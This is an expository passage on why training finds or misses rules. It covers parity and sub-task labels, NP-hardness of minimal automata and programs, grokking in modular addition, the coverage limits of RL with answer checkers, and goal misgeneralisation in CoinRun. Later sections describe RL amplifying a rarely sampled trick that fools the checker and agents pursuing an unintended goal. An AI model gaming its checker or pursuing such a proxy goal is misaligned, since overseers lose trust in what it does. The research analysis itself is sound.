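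Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that intermediate labels can make an otherwise infeasible parity learnable. They split the hidden bits into pairs, compute the parity of each pair, then pair up the results and repeat until one value is left. For 64 hidden bits, this takes 63 small parities. With 100 inputs, each small parity combines two values from at most 162 inputs and earlier results, so the learner has at most 13,041 pairs to consider each time. Without the intermediate labels, it has to choose among about 2 × 10²⁷ subsets of size 64.

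During training, the network receives the correct earlier results at every step, a practice called *teacher forcing*, but in use it relies on its own earlier results. Wies and colleagues showed that the error of the final answer is at most the sum of the errors on the individual steps, so a network that learns every step accurately also gets the final parity right. They also proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time, learns the task with polynomially many examples and updates.

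Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer, a simplified version of the architecture behind current language models. The transformer writes each intermediate parity into its input before computing the next, much as a language model writes out its reasoning. With teacher forcing, which gives it the correct intermediate results as it generates its chain, one gradient update is enough. Without teacher forcing, it can still learn in a number of updates that grows only logarithmically, if extra data lets it check its own steps. But the task is made much easier by a fixed part of the network that already turns the average of two bits into their parity, so training only has to find which two positions to combine.

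With enough intermediate labels, Wies and colleagues' method extends to every function that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute. This includes decryption, which no efficient algorithm can learn from inputs and final answers alone if the code is secure. Both results hold because the intermediate labels reveal the secret. If Alice published every step of her decryptions, Eve could work out the key. Similarly, only someone who knows the hidden subset can label the small parities. So the method helps most when people can already do the task and explain how, and least when they can only recognise a correct final answer.

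### Do language models face parity-like steps?

Barak and colleagues leave open whether real tasks, such as language processing and writing programs, contain subtasks that resemble parity. Such subtasks may be uncommon, because predicting ordinary text is usually more like recognising dogs than breaking a code, in that a partly correct rule already helps. People also write down worked solutions, definitions and easy exercises, which can serve as intermediate steps in a curriculum. But people may sometimes reason in several steps and write down only the result, and a model that learns from the text would then have to discover the whole computation at once.

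The theorem does not prevent a trained language model from solving parity problems. A model that has learned linear algebra from textbooks may recognise that 120 labeled examples form a system of equations, and solve it in its written reasoning. The gradients that produced this ability came from mathematical writing, which shows the intermediate steps, and not from the labels of the hidden parity.

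If language tasks contain parity-like steps, training would probably settle on a worse algorithm than the best one the network can represent. Suppose the correct label is x₁ unless bits 2 to 8 are all 1, in which case it is the parity of a hidden subset of fifty other bits. These exceptions make up one input in 128. A network that learns only x₁ is right on all the ordinary inputs and half of the exceptions, or 99.6% of inputs overall. The gradient then contains almost no information about a better rule.

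Here the intended model exists, and anyone who knows the subset can check it in seconds, but gradient descent stops at a rule that agrees with it on almost every input. This failure is much harder to notice than with a pure parity, where accuracy stays at 50%. Developers can't tell from the loss whether the remaining 0.4% is noise in the data or a rule that training cannot reach. If they know what the exceptions have in common, they can test them separately. But unless they can also supply the intermediate steps, the test will only confirm that the model is guessing on them.

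## The shortest program that fits the data, and what networks find in modular addition

Many explanations of why large networks predict well assume that gradient descent favours simple hypotheses among those that fit the data. But finding the simplest consistent hypothesis is usually much harder than finding any consistent hypothesis. For automata, programs and circuits, finding the simplest is NP-hard, and a search through all programs takes time exponential in the length of the program it finds. Networks trained on modular addition nevertheless end up with a compact rule, which researchers have recovered from the weights.

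### The smallest automaton

A finite automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol. We can easily build an automaton that fits a set of labeled strings by giving every beginning of a training string its own state. Suppose the strings contain only 1s, lengths 0 and 3 are positive, and lengths 1, 2 and 4 are negative. This construction gives five states, plus a rejecting state for anything longer. An automaton with three states in a circle also fits the data if the start state is the only accepting one. The smaller automaton accepts every string whose length is a multiple of 3, while the larger one accepts only the two positive examples.

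For strings over larger alphabets, E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest consistent automaton is NP-hard. *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth, 1989) showed that if the smallest automaton has n states, then for any fixed k, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent one with fewer than nᵏ states unless P = NP. With k = 3, an algorithm might return an automaton with a billion states when a thousand are enough. The result still holds if the algorithm may return a regular expression or a more flexible kind of automaton.

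Pitt and Warmuth's proof starts from an NP-hard puzzle in which variables must be set to true or false so that each listed group of three has exactly one true variable. Each variable becomes a letter. For a large prime p, a solution to the puzzle gives an automaton with p states in a circle, where the letters of true variables move it one state forward and all other letters leave it in place. Pitt and Warmuth construct examples that this automaton fits. One long positive example forces any automaton with fewer than pᵏ states to repeat a cycle, and the strings that lead around the cycle give linear equations modulo p. The negative examples ensure that some solution of these equations also solves the puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, every consistent automaton therefore has at least pᵏ states. An algorithm that always found a consistent automaton with fewer than pᵏ states when one with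 p states exists would therefore solve the puzzle.

The problem is hard partly because data is missing. Pitt and Warmuth report that Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin found a polynomial-time method for the case in which the examples include every string up to some length. For strings of up to 20 letters over a two-letter alphabet, the method needs 2,097,151 labeled strings. Dana Angluin then showed that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fraction of the strings is missing. In machine learning, the training data always leaves out some inputs, since otherwise there would be nothing to predict.

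A learner can still predict which strings these automata accept without finding the smallest automaton that fits the data. Whether a circular automaton accepts a string depends only on how often each letter occurs. The learner can accept a new string if adding and subtracting the letter counts of positive examples gives the new string's counts. As with three-term formulas and 3-CNFs, the hard part is writing the answer in a required form, which in this case is a short one.

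### Short programs and small circuits

Programs are the most general way to write down a rule. In 1991 Ker-I Ko asked how hard it is to decide whether any program within a given size and time limit fits a set of labeled examples. He also showed that the usual kind of proof in complexity theory could not establish that the problem is NP-hard. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that it is NP-hard with a different kind of proof, using a randomized reduction.

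The rules in Hirahara's construction are parities, so Gaussian elimination quickly finds a hypothesis that fits the examples. It is hard to determine whether any consistent hypothesis has a short description. Listing the positions in a parity over a million bits can take a million bits, but a regular subset such as "every seventh position" has a very short description. If many subsets are consistent with the examples, elimination returns one of them, whether or not a short program could generate it.

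Hirahara's theorem also covers approximate answers. It is NP-hard to distinguish a case where some program of size s fits every example from one where even much larger programs, with unlimited running time, do almost no better than chance. The larger programs can exceed s by a factor that grows with the number of input bits n, though more slowly than any fixed power of n.

The same question for circuits is whether, given the complete table of a Boolean function's values, some circuit of at most a given size computes the function. According to Hirahara, Leonid Levin reportedly delayed publishing his work on NP-completeness in the 1970s because he hoped to include a proof that this problem is NP-complete. Nobody has proved it yet. Hirahara did prove that the problem is NP-hard when the table has blanks, which makes it more like a training set. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) have since strengthened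 one of the theorems about approximation that his proof uses.

### Searching through all programs

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that considers every program. In *Solomonoff induction*, a program of l bits starts with weight 2⁻ˡ. The learner discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far, then predicts the next bit by a weighted vote among the rest. If a 100-bit program and a 120-bit program both fit, the shorter one has 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight.

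If some 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, this learner will make at most 1,000 wrong predictions, however long the sequence is. But no computer can carry out the method exactly, because some programs run forever without producing another bit, and no algorithm can identify all of them.

Levin found a way to search programs without knowing which ones stop. *Levin's search* divides the computing time among all programs according to their length. In round i, it runs every program of length l ≤ i for 2^(i−l) steps and checks any answer that appears. With a suitable encoding of programs, round i takes at most 2ⁱ steps in total. If a program of l bits produces an answer and checks it in t steps, the search succeeds after at most about 4 × 2ˡ × t steps. For t = 1,000 and a computer that takes a billion steps per second, 2ˡ × t steps would take:

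| Program length | Search time |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 30 bits | 18 minutes |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 50 bits | 36 years |
| 60 bits | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

The search does not always return the shortest program, since one that is ten bits longer but 2,000 times faster would finish first. The search time also depends heavily on the programming language. The expression (a+b)%113, which adds two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113, has nine characters. At eight bits per character, it is 72 bits long and would take about 150 million years to find. If the language had only the ten digits, a, b, +, % and two brackets, each character would need four bits and the search would take 19 hours, but designing such a language would require already knowing most of the answer.

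### The trigonometric rule for modular addition

Small neural networks can learn this operation from examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol with no digits, so a network could learn how the numbers were related only from the examples. In one run, they trained a network on half of the division table. Its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved little for 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after about a million.

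In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted the training pairs but did well on the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data. In between, its answers formed one of the roughly 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ ways to fill in the addition table that agree with the training pairs.

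The final network treats each number as a position on a circle, so that addition becomes rotation. A frequency k turns the number a into the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. The first layer of weights produces the sines and cosines of w·a and w·b, and the middle layers combine them using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for sines. The output weights then give each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is the correct remainder.

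With modulus 5 and k = 1, each number n is represented by the angle 72n°. For 3 + 4, the total angle is 504°, which is the same as 144°, the position of 2. The answers 0 to 4 score −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so 2 has the highest score. With modulus 113, a single frequency always gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, which is too close to the correct answer's score of 1 to distinguish them reliably. The network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer one higher scores about −2.

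Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the removed components had slightly harmed performance. These results are much stronger evidence for the account than a resemblance between the weights and sine waves would be.

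### How the rule replaces the memorised answers

*Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. At the settings that Nanda and colleagues used, the shrinkage was 0.1% per step, so a weight that the gradient did not maintain would halve in about 700 steps. They distinguish three phases of training:

| Passes through the data | What happens in the network |
|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | it memorises the training pairs |
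| 1,400–9,400 | the trigonometric rule forms, with little change in either loss |
| 9,400–14,000 | the memorised answers disappear, and the loss on new pairs falls suddenly |

Once the network fits the training pairs, the loss causes almost no further change in its weights. But the trigonometric rule can fit the same pairs with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. The sudden improvement comes late because the memorised answers keep interfering after the rule has formed. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to measure how the rule had gradually grown, and they had no general way to predict when the improvement would come.

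Their networks did not generalise without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a change to training that discourages overfitting). Power and colleagues needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most of the alternatives they tried, but their million-step run on division used no weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports late generalisation without weight decay on modular addition and subtraction, while the overall size of the weights was growing. Weight decay is therefore one way to favour the general rule, but it isn't necessary.

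The size of the weights still seems to affect the timing. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to a mismatch between how the training loss and the test loss depend on weight size. They could produce the delay on images, language and molecules, and remove it from arithmetic tasks. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tests this more directly on modular addition by rescaling the weights after each step to keep their overall size constant.

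### When training stops at memorising

The amount of training data strongly affects whether and when a network finds the rule. When Power and colleagues trained networks on 25–30% of the table for combining permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data increased the training time by 40–50%. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) fitted a formula to 384 training configurations on modular arithmetic. Doubling the data made generalisation about four times as fast, while doubling the network's width made it only about 1.2 times as fast. The formula explains roughly three quarters of the variation, so it is only approximate.

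With enough data, the delay can disappear. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the pairs modulo 97 because its networks learned the rule without a delay when given larger shares. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports a delay with 75% of the pairs, so the required share depends on the other settings. Too little data can also undo the learning. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal workings, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a general one. They therefore predicted that a network that had found the rule would go back to memorising if training continued on a smaller dataset, and experiments confirmed it.

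Settings that have nothing to do with the task can also decide the result. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) sorts 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 by their outcome. All the runs used the same 368 of the 529 pairs, and they differed only in the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and the weight decay. Four of them show the range:

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
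| 0.87 | 0.000033 | fits the training pairs but not the others |
| 2.36 | 0.000118 | generalises after about 8,300 steps |
| 1.43 | 0.001248 | fits the training pairs, then loses the fit |
| 28.70 | 0.000190 | never fits the training pairs |

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports that training on 20% of the pairs modulo 127 found the trigonometric solution at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but a memorising one at 0.005. The shortest program that fits the data was the same each time, so a method that reliably found it would have reached the same solution at all three rates.

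### Is deep learning a search for programs?

Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026) uses modular addition as a main example in explaining why deep learning works. Furman argues for the hypothesis that training performs a tractable kind of program search, which favours simple algorithms much as Solomonoff induction does. By a program he means a solution composed of simple pieces that each handle only a few inputs. He notes that many researchers already hold some version of this hypothesis.

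His most direct evidence comes from networks whose internal workings researchers have studied. Besides modular addition, he describes work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its nodes responds to dog heads, using input from nodes that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Other nodes detect cars by combining wheels, windows and car bodies. The network reuses the same edge detectors in many of these computations, as a programmer reuses a subroutine.

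Furman also gives indirect evidence. Approximating an arbitrary function of many inputs takes an exponential number of nodes, but a network of polynomial size can represent any Boolean circuit of polynomial size. The success of moderately sized networks therefore suggests that real tasks have compact solutions. If training favours simple programs, that would also explain why the same network generalises from true labels but only memorises random ones, since random labels have no short program. Networks with different architectures also often develop similar internal representations, as might happen if training led them to the same few good programs.

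These observations fit the hypothesis, but most of them also fit weaker ones. Training may not find a solution even when a small network can represent it, as parity shows. Similar representations could also come from similar training methods, which Furman acknowledges. He concedes that clean results like the one for modular addition are very rare, but suggests that the tools are at fault, just as neuroscientists who studied a microprocessor one transistor at a time would not find the video game it was running, even though the game is a program. This is a fair reply to the claim that no program exists, but it also makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because a failure to find a program no longer counts against it.

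Furman leaves two problems unsolved. The first is how to define a program in a space of continuous weights. A program cannot just be the function that the network computes, since a complete lookup table and the trigonometric rule are different programs that compute the same function for addition modulo 113. But if we move the weights gradually from one program to the other, the behaviour changes smoothly, with no obvious point at which the first becomes the second. Furman thinks the answer may involve directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. For example, a node that never activates contributes nothing, so a large network can behave like a smaller one. *Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that uses algebraic geometry, studies these directions.

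The other problem is explaining why a local search succeeds. Gradient descent follows a loss with no term for program length. In modular addition, weight decay favors small weights, but Furman says it is unclear how far this explanation extends. Explicit searches for short programs take exponential time, so if training does something similar in a reasonable time, there must be a reason. He suggests that simple programs may be steps toward more complex ones that share their parts. The staircase functions from the work on parity have this property, but nobody has shown that most real tasks do.

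In the comments on the essay, a reader called Mixa objected that parities are hard to learn by gradient descent. Furman agreed and added pseudorandom functions as another example. In both cases, Solomonoff induction would find the short program from relatively little data, but gradient descent can fail to. Training therefore cannot be a general search for short programs. At most, it finds those it can reach by small improvements.

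Another reader, Artemy, questioned the focus on programs because networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights and are therefore equally long as programs. He added that how well a network predicts new inputs depends only on the function it computes. Furman replied that two settings of the weights can compute the same function but change differently under further training, so the mechanism matters to the search. Artemy also observed that a universal preference for simplicity should make the choice of architecture less important than it is in practice. With small datasets, what counts as simple depends heavily on the language, as it did in the search for (a+b)%113.

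A third reader, who had studied program synthesis, first took the thesis to be the truism that programs are a kind of curve. After Furman explained it further, the reader was surprised that anyone doubted it. However, the reader expected networks to find fairly simple solutions rather than the simplest ones. The modular arithmetic experiments support this weaker claim.

### Short rules that training misses

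Power and colleagues also tried the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, whose formula is only slightly longer than the one for addition. Their networks fitted the training examples but did not generalize to the rest within 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table as training data. The rule may have been beyond this kind of training, or it may have needed much more time, but either way a short description was not enough. Even the network's rule for addition uses sines and cosines at five frequencies, which is hardly the shortest program that adds.

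The result was also unusually easy to check for modular addition, because the researchers had used the intended rule to produce the data and could test all 12,769 pairs. Suppose instead that the designers wanted the answer to be 0 whenever both numbers were above 110, and ordinary modular addition otherwise. Only four pairs would be exceptions. If the training data included none of them, ordinary modular addition would fit every example and be shorter than the intended rule, so even a perfect search for the shortest program would return the wrong one. Power and colleagues' networks learned an operation that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even, but their examples covered both cases. For AI systems with goals, researchers disagree about whether the intended model is the simple rule or the one with exceptions.

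## Reinforcement learning with an answer checker: policies that are rarely sampled

In every case so far, the training examples included the correct outputs. Developers now also train language models on mathematics and programming tasks for which they supply only a checker, a program that tests a finished answer. The checker may compare the model's final number with a stored solution, or run the model's code on test cases. The model must find an answer that passes, which makes this the most direct example of the gap between finding and checking. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the method as standard for improving mathematical reasoning.

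### The training loop

Training starts from a *base model*, which has learned to predict text during *pretraining*. Its *policy*, π(y|x), is the probability that it gives the response y to the prompt x. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model samples several responses to each problem, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. A gradient step then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

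A common version, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem and compares their rewards. Response i gets the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation), where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. If one response in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the problem has no effect on the weights.

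If a model solves a problem once in a million samples, it needs about a million samples to get its first reward. At eight samples per visit, training would have to return to the problem about 125,000 times. Even an exact average over all possible responses would give a weak signal. If z is the score the model gives its one correct answer, the probability p of that answer changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half but about 0.000001 when p is one in a million. An answer that is never sampled can become more likely only indirectly, through weight changes from training on other problems.

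Success rates this low arise easily when a solution has many steps. With ten steps, four options at each and a single rewarded path, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 paths. A model that chooses at random finds the rewarded path about once in a million samples, while one that picks the right option 80% of the time at every step finds it about once in nine samples. If the checker scored each step separately, finding the path would take at most 40 tries, much as intermediate labels make parity easier to learn.

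### How coverage limits the search

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask how much computation any method of this kind needs. They count how many times the learner samples a response from the model and how many times it requests a response's reward. The learner has no information about a response until it has sampled it. In the weaker version of this setup, it can sample only from the base model, while in the stronger version it can sample from the policy for any setting of the weights.

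The learner aims for a high value of average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the base model. Foster and colleagues call this "alignment", by which they mean only tuning a model towards a given reward. The theory does not cover whether the reward reflects what the designers want.

With this penalty, the best policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β),

where π_ref is the base model's policy. The *coverage coefficient* C is the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses. It is roughly the number of samples the base model needs before a good response appears. If the base model gives the only correct answer once in a million samples and β = 0.05, the best policy gives it 99.8% of the time, and C is about 998,000.

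Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw on the order of

min{C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2)}

samples, where d is the number of adjustable weights and rewards differ by at most 1. The proof hides one good response among many. The learner can sample from the base model until that response appears, which takes about C samples, or guess weights that make it likely, which takes a number of guesses exponential in d. The theorem needs no unproven assumption because it only counts samples. It holds even if the learner can sample from any setting of the weights.

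The SpannerSampling algorithm comes close to this limit. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model, but requests rewards only when a pair differs in a way that earlier pairs have not covered. It uses these rewards to fit a model that predicts the reward of other responses. It then draws more responses from the base model and keeps each one with a probability that rises with its predicted reward. The number of rewards it needs does not depend on C, while the number of samples grows in proportion to C, apart from polynomial factors. Poor coverage also means more computation after training, since the finished policy may need about C samples from the base model for every response it gives.

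Filtering the base model's samples in this way matters. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm *proper* if it requests rewards only for responses drawn from policies in the class it is training. They prove that no proper algorithm can be efficient in both data and time, even if its running time may be polynomial in e^(1/β), which is at least C. The proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about satisfiability that Blanc and colleagues also used for their stronger result.

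The reduction starts from the problem of finding variable values that make as many conjunctions in a given list true as possible. Each conjunction becomes a response. A policy almost always gives a useless blank response unless its weights encode values that make many of the conjunctions true, so finding a policy that explores well requires solving the original problem. SpannerSampling avoids this difficulty by exploring with policies outside the class, much as a learner avoids the hardness of three-term formulas by outputting a 3-CNF.

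The search can be much shorter if the learner can return to a partial answer and continue it in different ways. In the ten-step example, a perfect policy is about a million times as likely as a random one to produce the whole path, but only four times as likely to choose the right option at each step. A second algorithm by Foster and colleagues runs in time polynomial in this single-step ratio, provided the best policy has a suitable step-by-step form.

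Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, found a similar pattern for policy gradient methods, which include GRPO. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of rewards needed grows as 1/α. Where the base model does little better than chance, this number can grow exponentially with the length of the response, but it grows only linearly if each step is rewarded. Both papers study models in which training changes only the last layer, so their formulas don't directly predict how much training a full network would need.

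### What the base model can already solve

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model already does, the base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k samples. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 samples.

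They compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
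| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made a single answer far more reliable, but the trained model solved slightly fewer problems than the base model when both had 256 tries. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, another trained model solved 19, while its base model solved the same 19 and four more. However, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, a method called *distillation*, solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries tested.

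Lucky guesses may explain some of the base model's success at pass@k, but probably not all of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a sample only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and reports gains from training at every k. However, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base model also caught up with the trained model on programming tasks, where a guess would almost never pass all the tests.

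Another reply is that 450 steps are too few. *ProRL* (2025), cited by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), argued that prolonged training can solve problems the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives mixed evidence. After training had apparently levelled off, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. But the paper also tested 29 problems that a base model got wrong with its default answer and a trained version got right, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. Longer training clearly helped, but the base model might also have solved the extra problems if given enough samples.

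*What Broke & Why* (2026) again found that the base model overtakes the trained one as k grows, using Qwen3-14B on only 30 problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) provides contrary evidence, identifying 13 internal features that had no detectable link with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. These new features could still produce solutions that the base model would sometimes have found by other means.

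### Building new solutions from old parts

The best evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks in which researchers control what the base model has seen. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model on rules for rewriting strings of letters, one rule at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce a string to a single letter within 256 *tokens*, the units in which a language model writes. The reward depended on the format and the final letter, not on whether the steps in between were valid.

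At the harder levels, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens, so the model has to combine rules. For example, if *ae* becomes *c* and *bc* becomes *a*, then *bae* can become *a* in a single step. The base model solved none of the 32 test problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 samples per problem. After training, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 samples. None of its training problems came from these levels, and 60% came from the easiest one. It could therefore earn rewards on easier problems and learn from them shortcuts that the harder ones required.

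In a similar test on simplifying Boolean circuits, Qwen3-4B rarely solved any of the problems within 1,024 samples after ordinary pretraining and brief training on examples. After reinforcement learning, it was able to solve some within 16 samples. At four increasing levels of difficulty, with 40 problems each, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4.

Knowing the separate steps is not always enough. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught small models two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit modulo 10, so together they can turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The models learned to perform each operation almost perfectly. Some versions also saw 100 examples that mixed the two. All of them then went through the same reinforcement learning on mixed sequences:

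| Model | Mixed examples seen | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 7.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% |

Gemma improved without any mixed examples, although it had failed every test problem beforehand. According to Qu's logs, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once, with 64 samples per problem. Those few successes in 128,000 samples were apparently enough for it to start improving.

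These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues. A language model gives every possible response some probability above zero, so learning depends on whether useful responses appear often enough to earn rewards within the training budget. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the severity of the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that problems with no correct samples provide no successful reasoning to reinforce, so a model needs outside structure to learn from them. The artificial tasks supplied this structure through easier problems or a few worked examples. Ordinary mathematics problems don't come with such structure, and the evidence that models gain new abilities from them is weaker.

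### Which goals come within reach

AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go well without human examples. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has vastly more possible responses, so without pretraining it would almost never earn a reward. But pretraining also restricts the search, because the model mostly samples responses close to those it was already likely to produce.

This affects which goals a model can acquire, as well as which problems it can solve. Suppose a wrong goal earns the same reward as the intended one, and the base model acts on the wrong goal once in 100 samples and on the intended one once in 10,000. The best policy in Foster and colleagues' theory multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the wrong goal stays 100 times as common. Policy gradient without the penalty can widen the gap. In the simplest case, where each behaviour has its own score, a rewarded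 behaviour's score rises in proportion to how often the model already shows it, so the more common behaviour's score increases more. A stricter checker that rewarded only the intended goal would remove this advantage, but the model would still need about 10,000 samples to earn its first reward.

The experimental evidence for this concerns ways of reasoning rather than goals. Qu describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who varied the pretraining data and found that reinforcement learning then amplified different behaviours. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' rewriting task, the order of the pretraining steps also mattered. Two models saw string-shortening rules about equally often, but only the one that saw them in longer runs reliably learned to combine them. If goals behave similarly, pretraining can determine whether reinforcement learning reaches the intended policy. Developers can improve the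 odds with demonstrations, as Qu did with 100 examples, but only if they can demonstrate the behaviour they want.

The same limit makes some unwanted policies hard to reach, since a trick that fools the checker gets no reward until the model samples it. Large training runs weaken this protection. A trick that the model samples once in a million responses will appear about a thousand times in a billion. If the other seven responses in its group fail, the trick gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a genuine solution would.

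## The CoinRun agent: a goal that fits the training and is not the intended one

A reward can match the designers' goal exactly and still produce an agent that pursues something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The researchers trained agents to play simple video games, then changed one feature of each game. The agents still played skilfully but pursued the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation. They consider it potentially more dangerous because a competent agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one only causes accidents.

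### The game and the test

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin. Collecting the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, its designers deliberately kept it within reach of existing algorithms, which learn a nearly optimal policy given enough levels and training time.

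Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often the agent got the coin. It succeeded in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. That rate doesn't show partial success, because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. A crude policy that only moved right, jumped right or moved down and right, in random order, got the coin in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points may come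 entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent ran past the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it.

The agent has two parts, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic on 950 images from different stages of the game. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They also made the end wall permeable to find out whether the actor was heading for the wall or just to the right. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin in the same training run.

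### Why the training data could not decide

Suppose two policies avoid obstacles equally well, but one heads for the coin and the other for the right end of the level. Their rewards would be:

| Level | Position of the coin | "Reach the coin" | "Go right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level 1 | right end | 10 | 10 |
| Training level 2 | right end | 10 | 10 |
| … | right end | 10 | 10 |
| Training level 100,000 | right end | 10 | 10 |
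| Test level A | on the way to the right | 10 | 10 |
| Test level B | on a ledge away from the route | 10 | 0 |

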